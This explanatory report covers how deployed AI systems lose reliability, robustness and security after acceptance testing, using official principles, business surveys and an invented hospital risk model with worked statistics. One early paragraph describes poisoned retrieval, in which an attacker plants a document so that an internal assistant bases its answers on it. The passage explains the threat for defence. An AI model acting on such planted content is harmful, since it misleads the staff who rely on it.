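# Keeping deployed AI systems reliable, robust and secure after they pass their tests

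## What reliability, robustness and security mean for an AI system in use

An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or text. Hospitals use such systems to pick out patients at risk, and airlines use them to answer customers. Before an organisation puts a system into use, the system normally has to pass an acceptance test, in which staff compare its outputs on a set of cases with the correct answers. The organisation then uses it, often for years, on cases that nobody had seen at the time of the test. The system may do worse on these cases than it did on the test, possibly without crashing or showing an error message.

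Organisations that use AI tend to rank reliability, robustness and security at or near the top of their ethical concerns. A reliable system consistently performs as specified under the conditions its developers built it for. A robust system still performs acceptably when conditions or inputs differ from what the developers expected. A secure system resists people who try to manipulate, misuse or break it. A system can have all three properties at release and lose any of them later, so stability over time also matters. A stable system stays within the accepted performance limits for as long as it is in use.

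### How the properties come apart

An AI system can fail on ordinary requests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. This was a failure of reliability in the narrow sense, because customers routinely ask airlines about fares and no attacker was involved.

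A hypothetical hospital model estimates each new patient's risk of deterioration. Its developers trained it on patients with a full set of blood tests, and it performs consistently well for such patients. Then a patient arrives with nearly all of those tests missing, and the software fills the gaps with average values and returns a reassuringly low score. The model is still reliable for the patients it was built for, but it is not robust. The software could be robust without scoring this patient correctly, for example by withholding the score and alerting a nurse. *Measuring Robustness*, a training card produced with the UK's defence research laboratory, describes this sort of fallback, in which a system switches to a safe mode or hands over to a human operator. Pan and colleagues likewise count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the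 case to a person.

A system that copes with odd inputs can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. For example, an assistant that answers staff questions from a library of internal documents may handle spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences, and decline questions outside its field. An attacker could still add a document to the library, written so that the assistant will retrieve it and base its answer on it. Researchers call this poisoned retrieval. Pan and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that attackers can use it, or a similar corruption of a system's stored memory, to steer what the system does later. Tests with unusual inputs offer weak protection against such attacks because they cover oddities that occur by accident, whereas an attacker searches for an input that does damage and tries again after a failure.

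A system can also be secure without having the other properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives an example of an undesirable system that is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. The document is a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, which the institute is now revising.

### How official principles bundle them

Official texts rarely separate the three properties, and both texts examined here say a system should keep them over time. The older is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under its principle 1.4, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.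 The principle does not use the word "reliable", but functioning appropriately in normal use means the same thing. In 2024 ministers revised the text to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment. Principle 1.4 also leaves room for judgement with phrases such as "as appropriate". Even so, the OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle in their own frameworks and guidance.

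The UK Ministry of Defence groups all three qualities under "Reliability", the fifth of five ethical principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The principle reads: "AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure." The ministry explains that systems must perform as expected within acceptable parameters, and that regular review and testing of those parameters must assure reliability "on an ongoing basis", particularly as systems learn or move into new contexts. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a government blog post by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, summarises the principle in different words. It adds "safe" to the list and describes the qualities as "regularly monitored, audited and evaluated".

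Two years later, the Ministry of Defence defined the three terms separately in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to its own staff. A system is "reliable" if its behaviour meets the intended outcome within acceptable performance criteria, even if nobody can predict each output. It is "robust" if it responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design, though the ministry admits that developers are unlikely to be able to identify all such inputs in advance. "Secure" covers accidental data loss, hostile action and weaknesses where AI components connect to other systems. The directive also adds maintainability, which is how easily engineers can fix errors and update the software as its environment changes.

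Under the directive, staff cannot expect AI to be reliable outside the operating context its developers designed it for, and even within that context they have no guarantee that it will be free of errors. A claim that a system is reliable therefore means little until someone states the context and the tolerable error rate. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until the appropriate level of management has reviewed it.

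Practice may not fully match the directive, which the ministry's own cover note describes as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The principles remain in force. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), a record of parliamentary answers, shows that the minister Luke Pollard confirmed in October 2025 that all defence uses of AI must address safety, ethical and legal considerations in line with the five principles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials were discussing a refresh of the wider approach by that December and saw it as an opportunity to reaffirm the commitment to ethical principles.

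"Reliability", "robustness" and "security" mean different things in different texts, which matters when reading a supplier's claims. In the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, an explanatory page, robustness includes withstanding digital security risks, which the narrower definitions assign to security. The training card *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development* also puts adversarial attacks under robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), on AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, uses "reliability" as the umbrella term for four things: consistency across repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the consequences of failure are). The narrower definitions are useful in practice because each calls for a different kind of test.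 Ordinary cases test reliability, deliberately unusual cases test robustness, and people trying to break the system test security.

Engineers outside AI have long defined reliability over a period of time. The international standard that NIST quotes defines it as performance without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions", and NIST extends the interval to include the whole lifetime of the system. Pan and colleagues turn this into a requirement that anyone who claims a system is reliable must define what counts as a failure, specify the operating conditions and document the evidence. The evidence is valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, and the language model presents it as current. The technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed.

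### The stages of a system's life, and the wait for labels

An AI system goes through six stages: training, acceptance testing, release, use, updates and withdrawal. In training, developers fit a model to past cases whose answers they know. Use is usually by far the longest stage. Updates happen during use and may bring a new version of the model, fresh training data or a changed setting. The OECD has separate phases for design and data collection but none for updates. It notes that the phases often repeat and need not follow in order, and that the decision to retire a system can come at any point while it operates. An update in effect returns the system to the earlier stages, and some of the old test evidence may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues recommend that the organisation document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects.

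During training and testing, developers have labels, the correct answers against which they score the system's output. In use, the system is needed because nobody knows the correct answer yet, and this lack of labels causes much of the later difficulty. The invented hospital model scores a patient on the day of admission. The hospital learns over the following days whether the patient deteriorates, and the label is ready only when someone has entered the outcome in the record and someone else has matched it to the original score. A lender that predicts defaults may wait years for its labels, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have defaulted.

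For systems that write text, the label may not exist until an expert produces it. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, Tennison (2026) reports from her work as chair of a UK government panel that the outputs of large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT, are hard to evaluate even when the system draws on authoritative documents. Evaluation is hardest where public bodies have no collection of queries with good, correct answers to compare against.

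### An invented hospital model and its measures

Figures make the later problems easier to follow. Suppose the invented hospital admits 10,000 patients a month, of whom 500, or 5%, deteriorate. The model gives each patient a probability of deterioration, and the software flags everyone above a cutoff that the hospital has chosen. Once all the labels are in, a month looks like this:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
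|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. If the hospital lowers the cutoff for flagging, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, because the system catches more of the 500 true cases but also raises more false alarms among the 9,500 non-cases.

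A nurse who responds to an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the patient really is in danger. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and here it is 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are false, even though the model clears nine in ten of the patients who stay well, because those patients outnumber the others by 19 to 1. A 10% error rate among them produces more alarms than an 80% success rate among the few who deteriorate, so the positive predictive value depends on how common deterioration is as well as on the model.

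Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The model scores 89.5%, but a useless program that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients the model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should deteriorate, and the predicted risks for the whole month should add up to about 500 patients. Calibration can fail while every figure in the table stays the same. If a fault doubled every probability and the hospital doubled its cutoff to match, the software would flag the same patients, but a patient shown to the doctor as having a 40% risk would really have a 20% risk. This matters wherever staff use the probability to decide how urgently to act.

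None of these figures shows whether the model is good enough. *Measuring Reliability*, another of the defence training cards, requires systems that replace people or established methods to be at least as reliable as what they replace. The invented hospital therefore has to find out how many of the 500 its nurses and doctors used to catch in time. Suppose it does so and accepts the model on condition that sensitivity stays at 75% or above.

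### One measurement and a continuing duty

The model passes with a sensitivity of 80% and goes into use. Two years later, its sensitivity has fallen to 70%, while its specificity and the number of deteriorating patients are unchanged. It now catches 350 of these patients a month and misses 150, up from 100. This breaches the limit the hospital set, but the software runs normally, ward staff see 1,300 alarms a month instead of 1,350, a drop of less than 4%, and overall accuracy has moved only from 89.5% to 89.0%. The acceptance test result is still correct for the cases tested, but it no longer describes the model's current performance. The hospital will find out about the decline only if someone compares the model's output with what happened to the patients.

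On 4 December 2026, a group of AI leaders launched the Dumfries House Principles, a voluntary framework initiated by King Charles. Sir John Lazar, president of the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, said that to put it into practice engineers would have to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, test and monitor systems "as they evolve", and have the means to intervene when things go wrong (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026).

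Over three years, the hypothetical hospital will run about 360,000 admissions through a model it tested once, before release. Its staff need to know how to tell, in any month, whether the model still performs within the limits they accepted, and what to do when it does not.

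## Deciding how much weight reliability gets among ethical principles

Checking the invented hospital's model every month for three years takes money and staff time, and the hospital has other ethical duties to the same patients. It must protect their records, treat groups of patients fairly and be able to explain why a nurse did or did not come. How much effort the hospital puts into reliability depends partly on how it ranks reliability against these duties. Many large companies rank reliability high, usually alongside privacy and security. People asked about values instead of risks often choose differently.

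### The risks that companies call relevant

For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The survey ran in February and March 2024 and covered about 20 countries. Respondents could select any number of 13 risks as "relevant to your current and future AI models/systems".

Privacy and data governance came first with 51%, followed by cybersecurity with 47% and reliability with 45%. The questionnaire's examples of reliability risks were output errors, model failure and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Human interaction risks, such as misuse and over-reliance by users, were at 35%, fairness at 29% and accountability at 26%.

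The two-point gap between reliability and cybersecurity means little in a sample of 1,000, but the 16-point gap between reliability and fairness is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the sample was not random. A recruitment firm found the respondents through channels such as LinkedIn, and the researchers excluded companies that neither named an AI risk nor expected to face AI regulation within five years. Concern among large companies in general is therefore probably lower than these percentages suggest, though it is less clear why this selection would change their order.

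Newer figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The institute and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in two successive years. The table shows the percentage of respondents who considered each risk relevant and the percentage who said their organisation was actively mitigating it.

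| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Mitigated, 2024 | Mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60 | 74 | 55 | 71 |
| Cybersecurity | 66 | 72 | 53 | 61 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 63 | 50 | 53 |
| Personal privacy | 60 | 54 | 46 | 44 |
| Explainability | 40 | 36 | 26 | 23 |
| Equity and fairness | 34 | 30 | 29 | 22 |

Inaccuracy is the item closest to reliability. In 2024 it was level with privacy and behind cybersecurity and regulatory compliance. A year later it ranked first, just ahead of cybersecurity, while privacy, explainability and fairness all fell.

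The rise of 14 points is too large for chance alone to explain if both samples were random, but the two groups of respondents may have differed. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the first round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that the second covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. A different mix of industries could move the figures by several points. The survey also had no respondents from China.

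Executives' own experience of AI errors may explain part of the rise. CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, an article on another McKinsey survey from 2025, reports that 51% of respondents had seen at least one negative consequence of AI. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%.

On this evidence, reliability is at or near the top of the risks that large companies recognise, though it came first in only one survey, in one year, by two points.

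### What people choose when the question is about values

Calling a risk relevant is different from calling a principle important, and several researchers have asked about importance directly.

For *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) emailed 8,000 software developers at Microsoft in July 2025 and analysed 860 valid responses. They asked about the AI tools that developers use in their own work. For each kind of task, respondents had to pick the five most important of eight principles. They chose reliability and safety in 85% of cases, privacy and security in 77%, transparency in 72%, keeping to the user's goals in 68%, and accountability and steerability (the user's ability to redirect the tool) in 67% each. Fairness and inclusiveness came last with 32% each.

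The developers' choices varied with the task. Based on odds the researchers estimated, a typical developer had about a 17% chance of picking fairness for programming and about a 39% chance for documentation, mentoring and dealing with clients. The chance of picking reliability fell from about 95% to 90% in design and planning. One developer valued creative suggestions in that work and was "willing to tolerate errors".

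*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader survey of three groups in the United States. After inattentive respondents were removed, the groups were 516 people in a sample matched to the census, 607 paid online workers and 140 people who work on AI. Each person chose five of 12 values for AI systems in general. In the census sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the census sample did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

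This looks like the reverse of the result at Microsoft, where people who build software put fairness last, but the two groups were thinking about different systems. Microsoft's developers chose principles for tools they use themselves, where a mistake wastes their time. The practitioners in the 2022 survey chose principles for AI in general, which includes systems that decide who gets a loan. Most of these practitioners had also answered an open call on Twitter, which may have attracted people interested in AI ethics.

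Jakesch and colleagues then asked what a product team should do when two values conflict. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. A majority put privacy ahead of performance, even if this made the system's predictions less accurate. The census sample split almost equally between performance and fairness. Across the groups, respondents favoured performance for a medical system and a film recommender, but fairness for a bank and a marketing company.

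In another survey, transparency had the most support. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and people working in law from 20 countries. Respondents rated each principle on an agreement scale, and 77.8% supported transparency, 71.7% accountability and 69.7% privacy. Eight more people supported transparency than privacy, which came third. The researchers recruited through their own industry contacts, legal forums and social media, so a slightly different set of contacts could have produced another order.

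Published AI ethics guidelines do not put reliability first either. A review by Jobin and colleagues found that they largely converge on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, and that beneficence, autonomy, trust and dignity also recur. Reliability does not appear among these principles under its own name. Jakesch and colleagues drew their list of values from this review and added performance, because AI researchers use it to compare models and to decide whether to deploy them.

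A count like this shows how often a principle appears in documents, not how much weight their authors give it. It also depends on wording. For example, a count of the word "reliable" would miss the OECD's principle 1.4. Such counts probably include much of what engineers mean by reliability under "safety".

### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because one survey covered risks and the other covered principles. A retailer that uses AI only to forecast stock levels may care a great deal about fairness and still see no fairness risk in its own systems, even though its forecasts can be wrong. Almost every AI system can produce errors, whereas unfair treatment arises mainly in systems that sort or serve people, so a question about relevant risks favours reliability. The figures of 45% and 74% are best read as the share of organisations that expect reliability problems.

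The question's format also produces a ranking of the principles. At Microsoft, every respondent picked five of eight principles, so the percentages add up to 500, and each principle would get 62.5% if people chose at random. Support for one principle can rise only if support for another falls. The 32% for fairness therefore shows that developers placed it behind the other principles, not whether they consider it important. Choudhuri and colleagues chose this format because people who rate principles one at a time tend to rate them all highly. They warn that "All remain essential".

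Jakesch and colleagues asked the same people both to rate values separately and to choose among them. Respondents generally called the seven values they rated separately very or extremely important, but a clear order appeared when they could make only five choices. Reuel and colleagues set no limit, but their respondents ticked an average of between four and five of the 13 risks, so they may in effect have been prioritising as well.

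Another problem is that several of the labels cover more than one property. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that a safe system "performs reliably and safely", so the 76% who chose safety may have been thinking of physical harm, dependable results or both. Microsoft's framework, from which Choudhuri and colleagues took most of their principles, pairs reliability with safety and privacy with security. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, three-quarters of senior leaders worried about "cybersecurity and privacy risk", but we can't tell how many worried about only one of them. McKinsey's "inaccuracy", by contrast, is narrower than reliability, because a model can be accurate on average and still give different answers to the same question on different days.

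None of the lists that Reuel, McKinsey, Choudhuri and Jakesch used has an item for performance that worsens after release. A respondent concerned about this would have had to tick "reliability", "inaccuracy" or "performance". The surveys therefore support the claim that companies worry about wrong outputs, but do not show how much they worry about outputs that become wrong later.

Finally, the respondents differ in what they stand to lose. Executives answer for lawsuits and lost customers, while developers answer for the code they approve. Few of these surveys included the people affected by a decision, such as patients or loan applicants. The main exception is the census sample. Its members put safety first and rated most values as more important than the practitioners did.

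### Whether the other principles depend on reliability

Even if every survey respondent ranked reliability first, that would not show that it ought to come first. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that opinion research, including their own, can inform ethical decisions but cannot replace ethical reasoning.

The main argument for dealing with reliability before the other ethical principles is that they depend on it. An organisation approves a system, and makes ethical promises about it, based on what it knows of the system's behaviour. Suppose the invented hospital has checked that its model catches deteriorating men and women equally often. If the model then gets worse for women, the promise of fairness fails too. If the hospital also tells patients how often the model is wrong, it misinforms them once the error rate changes, even though it published the figure in good faith. Accountability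 suffers as well, because the manager who approved a model with a sensitivity of 80% now answers for one with 70%.

Many of the Microsoft developers reasoned this way. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that respondents wanted correctness, security and control in place before they expected credible support for broader human values. One developer agreed that all the principles were important but asked "but at which stage?", and said the tools did not yet do the basics well. The researchers suggest reading the results as an "order of operations" for current tools.

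The argument that the other principles depend on reliability fails if taken strictly. A secure but inaccurate system, like the one in NIST's example, keeps patients' records confidential even when its predictions are wrong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the other principles lose much of their value when a system does its main job badly. Few patients would be content with a model that keeps their data perfectly secure but fails to detect that their condition is getting worse.

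Reliability also depends on transparency and accountability. The developers wanted transparency so that they could check whether a tool was reliable, by verifying its assumptions and catching its hallucinations. Reuel and colleagues similarly note that accountability mechanisms support reliability. In the hospital, a drop in sensitivity may go unnoticed for years if nobody has the job of looking for it. If being a precondition were enough to rank a principle first, there would be a case for ranking transparency and accountability first too.

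#### A system can be reliably unfair

A system can reliably meet a specification that is itself unfair. Suppose the hospital has no direct record of deterioration, so it trains the model to predict which patients doctors will transfer to intensive care. If its doctors have transferred women later than men with the same condition, the model will learn this pattern and give women lower scores. Its predictions will match the recorded transfers equally well for both sexes, month after month, so it will pass every reliability test while delaying care for women. Making the model more reliable would only make it reproduce the doctors' habit more exactly.

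A defender of the precondition argument can reply that this is a fault in the specification, and that a reliable system is at least predictable, so the hospital can correct the fault once and expect the correction to hold. If the model were erratic, it would be hard even to establish that women were getting worse treatment. This reply has some force, but defenders who make it must accept that someone has to judge whether the target is fair before anyone can usefully ask how reliably the model meets it, so fairness comes first in designing a system.

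#### Good averages can hide a badly served group

Suppose now that the labels are sound and that 100 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month speak little of the hospital's language. Their notes are shorter, so the model has less to work with. It catches 345 of the other 400 patients and 55 of these 100:

| | Deteriorated | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak the hospital's language | 400 | 345 | 55 | 86% |
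| Speak little of it | 100 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| All | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The overall sensitivity is still 80%, above the hospital's minimum of 75%. The smaller group makes up only a fifth of the patients who deteriorate but almost half of those the model misses. A hospital that put reliability first and measured it only as an average would be satisfied with this model.

Defining reliability to include performance across groups solves much of this problem. Reuel and colleagues define it as requiring reliable performance "across all relevant (sub-) groups", and some of the Microsoft developers regarded fairness as part of reliability and safety. If the invented hospital applied its 75% limit to each group, the model would fail. But someone still has to decide which groups are relevant, and a statistical definition of reliability cannot settle that. An engineer thinking only about average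 error might not consider grouping people by language. The wider definition also makes survey answers harder to interpret, because the executives who ticked "reliability" saw examples about output errors and model failure, but none about groups.

#### Principles may be minimum requirements

Another objection is that the principles should not be ranked at all. An aircraft needs sound wings and working brakes, and better brakes do not make up for a cracked wing. Similarly, a hospital might set minimum standards for a model's sensitivity, its consistency across groups and its protection of records, and use the model only while it meets all of them. Choudhuri and colleagues' warning that all the principles remain essential fits this view.

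Minimum requirements leave some choices open, because improving one property can make another worse. Stanford HAI reviews recent experiments in which training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently degraded others. Improving privacy reduced fairness, for instance, and improving safety reduced accuracy. The institute also found no framework for handling such trade-offs. If a hospital cannot meet two of its minimums at once, it has to lower one of them or do without the model. Even if it meets them all, it must still decide how to spend any money left over, and which fault to repair first when several appear together.

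Even so, minimum requirements are easier to defend than a ranking for a system that affects people's health. A ranking encourages an organisation to accept a large failure of fairness in exchange for a small gain in accuracy, and the precondition argument doesn't justify that. The argument does show that measuring reliability is a sensible place to start, provided that the hospital has first decided what the model should predict and which groups it will check. To find out whether its model misses more patients in one language group, the hospital needs to know which patients deteriorated and match them to the model's scores. It needs the same records to calculate overall sensitivity, so once it has done this for reliability, adding a column for language takes little extra work.

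### What organisations do about the risks they name

Organisations can rank a principle highly in a survey without acting on it, so it helps to check what they do. Reuel and colleagues gave each company two scores. The organisational score covered areas such as policies, risk management and support from senior leaders. The operational score covered measures in the AI systems themselves, such as protection against adversarial attacks or estimates of how uncertain an output is. While 9% of companies reached the top level on the organisational score, only 0.8% did on the operational score, and no company did on both.

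Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Organisational processes were scored in steps of 25 points, so a company still introducing a process earned partial credit. A technical measure earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and otherwise none. For both scores, a company needed an average of at least 87.5 to reach the top level, which is much harder without partial credit. Some questions also did not let respondents say that a measure did not apply to them. Companies that had ticked more risks answered questions about more measures, and they tended to score lower.

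The average operational score, about 35 out of 100, is more informative. On average, companies had roughly a third of the listed measures fully working for the risks they had called relevant, and 7% had none. These figures cover all the risks together, so they do not show whether companies do more about reliability than about fairness.

In 2025, 74% of respondents to the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey called inaccuracy relevant and 71% reported mitigating it, a gap of three points. The gap was eight points for fairness, 10 for privacy and 11 for cybersecurity. Companies appear to do most about the risk they name most often. The share mitigating unfairness fell from 29% to 22% in a year. Ranking one principle above others can therefore affect the lower-ranked ones, although the survey cannot show that work on accuracy took resources away from fairness.

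Almost every company worried about inaccuracy claims to be mitigating it, although companies in the earlier survey had only a third of their measures in full operation. Both can be true, because a company needs just one measure to report that it is mitigating a risk. Some may also have counted plans, since McKinsey described around 55% of organisations in the first round as investing in reducing inaccuracy, and Stanford HAI gives the same percentage as mitigating it that year.

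Self-assessment results also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders, and 33% placed their organisation at the "embedded" stage, the most advanced one it reports. That is far higher than 0.8%, partly because PwC's respondents judged the whole organisation, whereas Reuel and colleagues calculated a level from answers about individual measures. Asking for detail seems to lower the result. This fits an older survey described in BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, in which the consultancy BCG found in 2021 that 55% of respondents had overestimated how far their own programme had developed.

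Executives also have reasons to present their companies well, and Reuel and colleagues list this tendency among the limits of their survey, along with self-selection and the exclusion of smaller companies. Respondents were anonymous, which should reduce the tendency but not remove it. In the survey, 88% of the companies believed that the developers of the underlying models were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. An executive who thinks so may rank reliability high and still regard it as the developer's job.

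The consultancies have an interest too. Four of the seven people who wrote the study by Reuel and colleagues work for Accenture, and McKinsey, PwC, KPMG and BCG also sell advice on AI. This gives them a reason to find that companies are behind and that spending more would pay, but little reason to prefer reliability to fairness, since they can charge for help with either. McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to see material benefits from AI, and concludes that such investment is a "key enabler" of value. But large companies spend more, so size alone could explain at least some of the association. In the same survey, 41% of organisations with revenue of $30 billion or more expected to invest at that level, while most of those below $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million.

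None of the percentages on mitigation comes from inspecting a working system. An executive whose company tested its model once, before release, could honestly report that the company was mitigating the risk of inaccuracy.

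## Testing before acceptance, and what a pass leaves unproved

Testing a model once, before release, gives a company some evidence that the model works. How widely that evidence applies depends on the test's design and on whether later cases resemble the test cases.

### How an acceptance test works

The invented hospital starts by writing down what the model is for. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a 2026 review of AI for brain scans, recommends that studies state a model's intended role, target population and decision threshold. The hospital's model uses a full set of blood tests to score adults on the day of admission, and a nurse visits everyone who scores above the cutoff. Children and patients with missing blood tests fall outside this description, so even a perfect test result would not show how well the model works for them.

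Next, the hospital sets a limit for each kind of error. It already requires a sensitivity of at least 75%. Suppose it also requires a specificity of at least 88%, because its nurses cannot answer more than about 1,140 false alarms a month. Overall accuracy can hide the more harmful kind of error. For example, the fraud detector in Deloitte's *Ensuring Reliable AI in Real World Situations* makes fewer mistakes in total by letting more fraud through. The hospital should fix its limits and its cutoff before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves.

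The hospital then chooses the test cases, which should be patients the model has not trained on, taken in the order they were admitted. Collecting 200 patients who deteriorated and 200 who did not would save a lot of work and still give fair estimates of sensitivity and specificity. But the model would flag 160 of the first group and 20 of the second, for a positive predictive value of 89%, compared with about 30% on the wards.

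Finally, staff run the model, compare its output with the labels and check the results against the limits. Suppose the test covers 4,000 consecutive admissions. The model flags 160 of the 200 patients who deteriorated and leaves 3,420 of the other 3,800 unflagged. Sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 90%, and the model passes.

### How much of the score is chance

With another 200 deteriorating patients, the model might have caught 154 or 167. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of 80% gives a 95% interval of about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the hospital repeated the test many times on new patients of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity.

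The lower end is just under the hospital's limit. The estimate of specificity is far more certain, at 89% to 91%, because the test included 3,800 patients who stayed well.

The hospital accepted the model because its measured sensitivity was above 75%. Under that rule, a model with a true sensitivity of 72% would pass about one time in five. A stricter hospital could require the whole interval to lie above 75%, which means the model must catch at least 161 of the 200 deteriorating patients. The invented model would then have failed by one patient, and a model with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail slightly more than half the time. Testing on more deteriorating patients makes it less likely that a weak model passes or a good one fails. With 800 such patients the interval shrinks to 77%–83%, but the hospital would need about 16,000 admissions to find that many.

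Results for subgroups are even less precise. A group that makes up a fifth of the deteriorating patients contributes 40 cases, so a measured sensitivity of 80% has an interval of roughly 68% to 92%.

All these intervals are valid only if cases are independent and future patients come from the same distribution as the test patients. Counting one patient's five admissions as five separate cases violates the first condition and makes the interval too narrow. Collecting more cases does not make the second condition true. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI gets worse in use, conclude that it does not hold in practice, because patients and clinical practice differ between hospitals and change over time. The intervals therefore describe the uncertainty only while conditions match those of the test.

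### Why a random split hides change over time

Developers often make a test set by shuffling old records and holding back a random fifth. Suppose the hospital has records from January to December and its laboratory replaced a blood analyser in July. After shuffling, the training set and the test set both include readings from the new analyser, so the test cannot show how well the model works with a machine that was absent from its training data. The developers could test this by training the model on records from January to June and testing it on those from July to December.

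*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random splits with tests on later data for three models that predict clicks on advertisements. It measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Random splits gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than a test on the nearest later day. They also made calibration look better, with average errors 55% to 74% as large as those on the later day. When the researchers moved the start date, however, the AUC gap vanished, and only the simplest model still looked much better calibrated than it was. A random split may therefore do little harm when the data change little, but developers cannot know in advance whether that will be the case.

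The choice of split can also affect which model a buyer prefers. *TabReD* (2024) compared several types of model on random and time-based splits of the same size and found that the models ranked differently on each. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had a smaller lead on the time-based splits.

Averaging over many random splits does not solve the problem. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which researchers tracked for two and a half years how well models predicted deaths in hospital. Ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the old data into ten parts and tests on each in turn, was a poor guide to how well the models held up.

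Tests on later-period data also have faults, because the newest cases may not have labels yet, and those that do may be unusual. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only finished trials, so sorting them by start date filled the test set with short trials. The researchers sorted by completion date instead. The invented hospital would have the same problem if it closed its test set while its long-stay patients were still on the wards.

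A later period may also differ for reasons that have little to do with time. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting clinical assessments, tested on later patients who were a very different mix from the earlier ones, so it interprets its result as robustness to a new mix of patients rather than to time. It helps to hold back some cases from the training period too, as *Drift Happens* (2026) does, and to measure any later decline against the score on those cases.

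### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Even a well-chosen test may not distinguish models that work differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. These models may rely on different patterns in the data, and the differences appear only when conditions change.

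The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the normal images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

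The average fall of 56 points is much bigger than the differences between copies, so picking a better random seed would not have prevented the drop. A larger model, trained on far more images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated set, but its copies still varied several times as much there as on the normal images.

In a medical experiment closer to the invented hospital, D'Amour and colleagues used the records of US veterans to train 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Doctors often order extra blood tests outside the morning routine for patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test partly reflects their concern. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the versions' scores, which had been almost the same, became more varied. When two versions differed only in their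 random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

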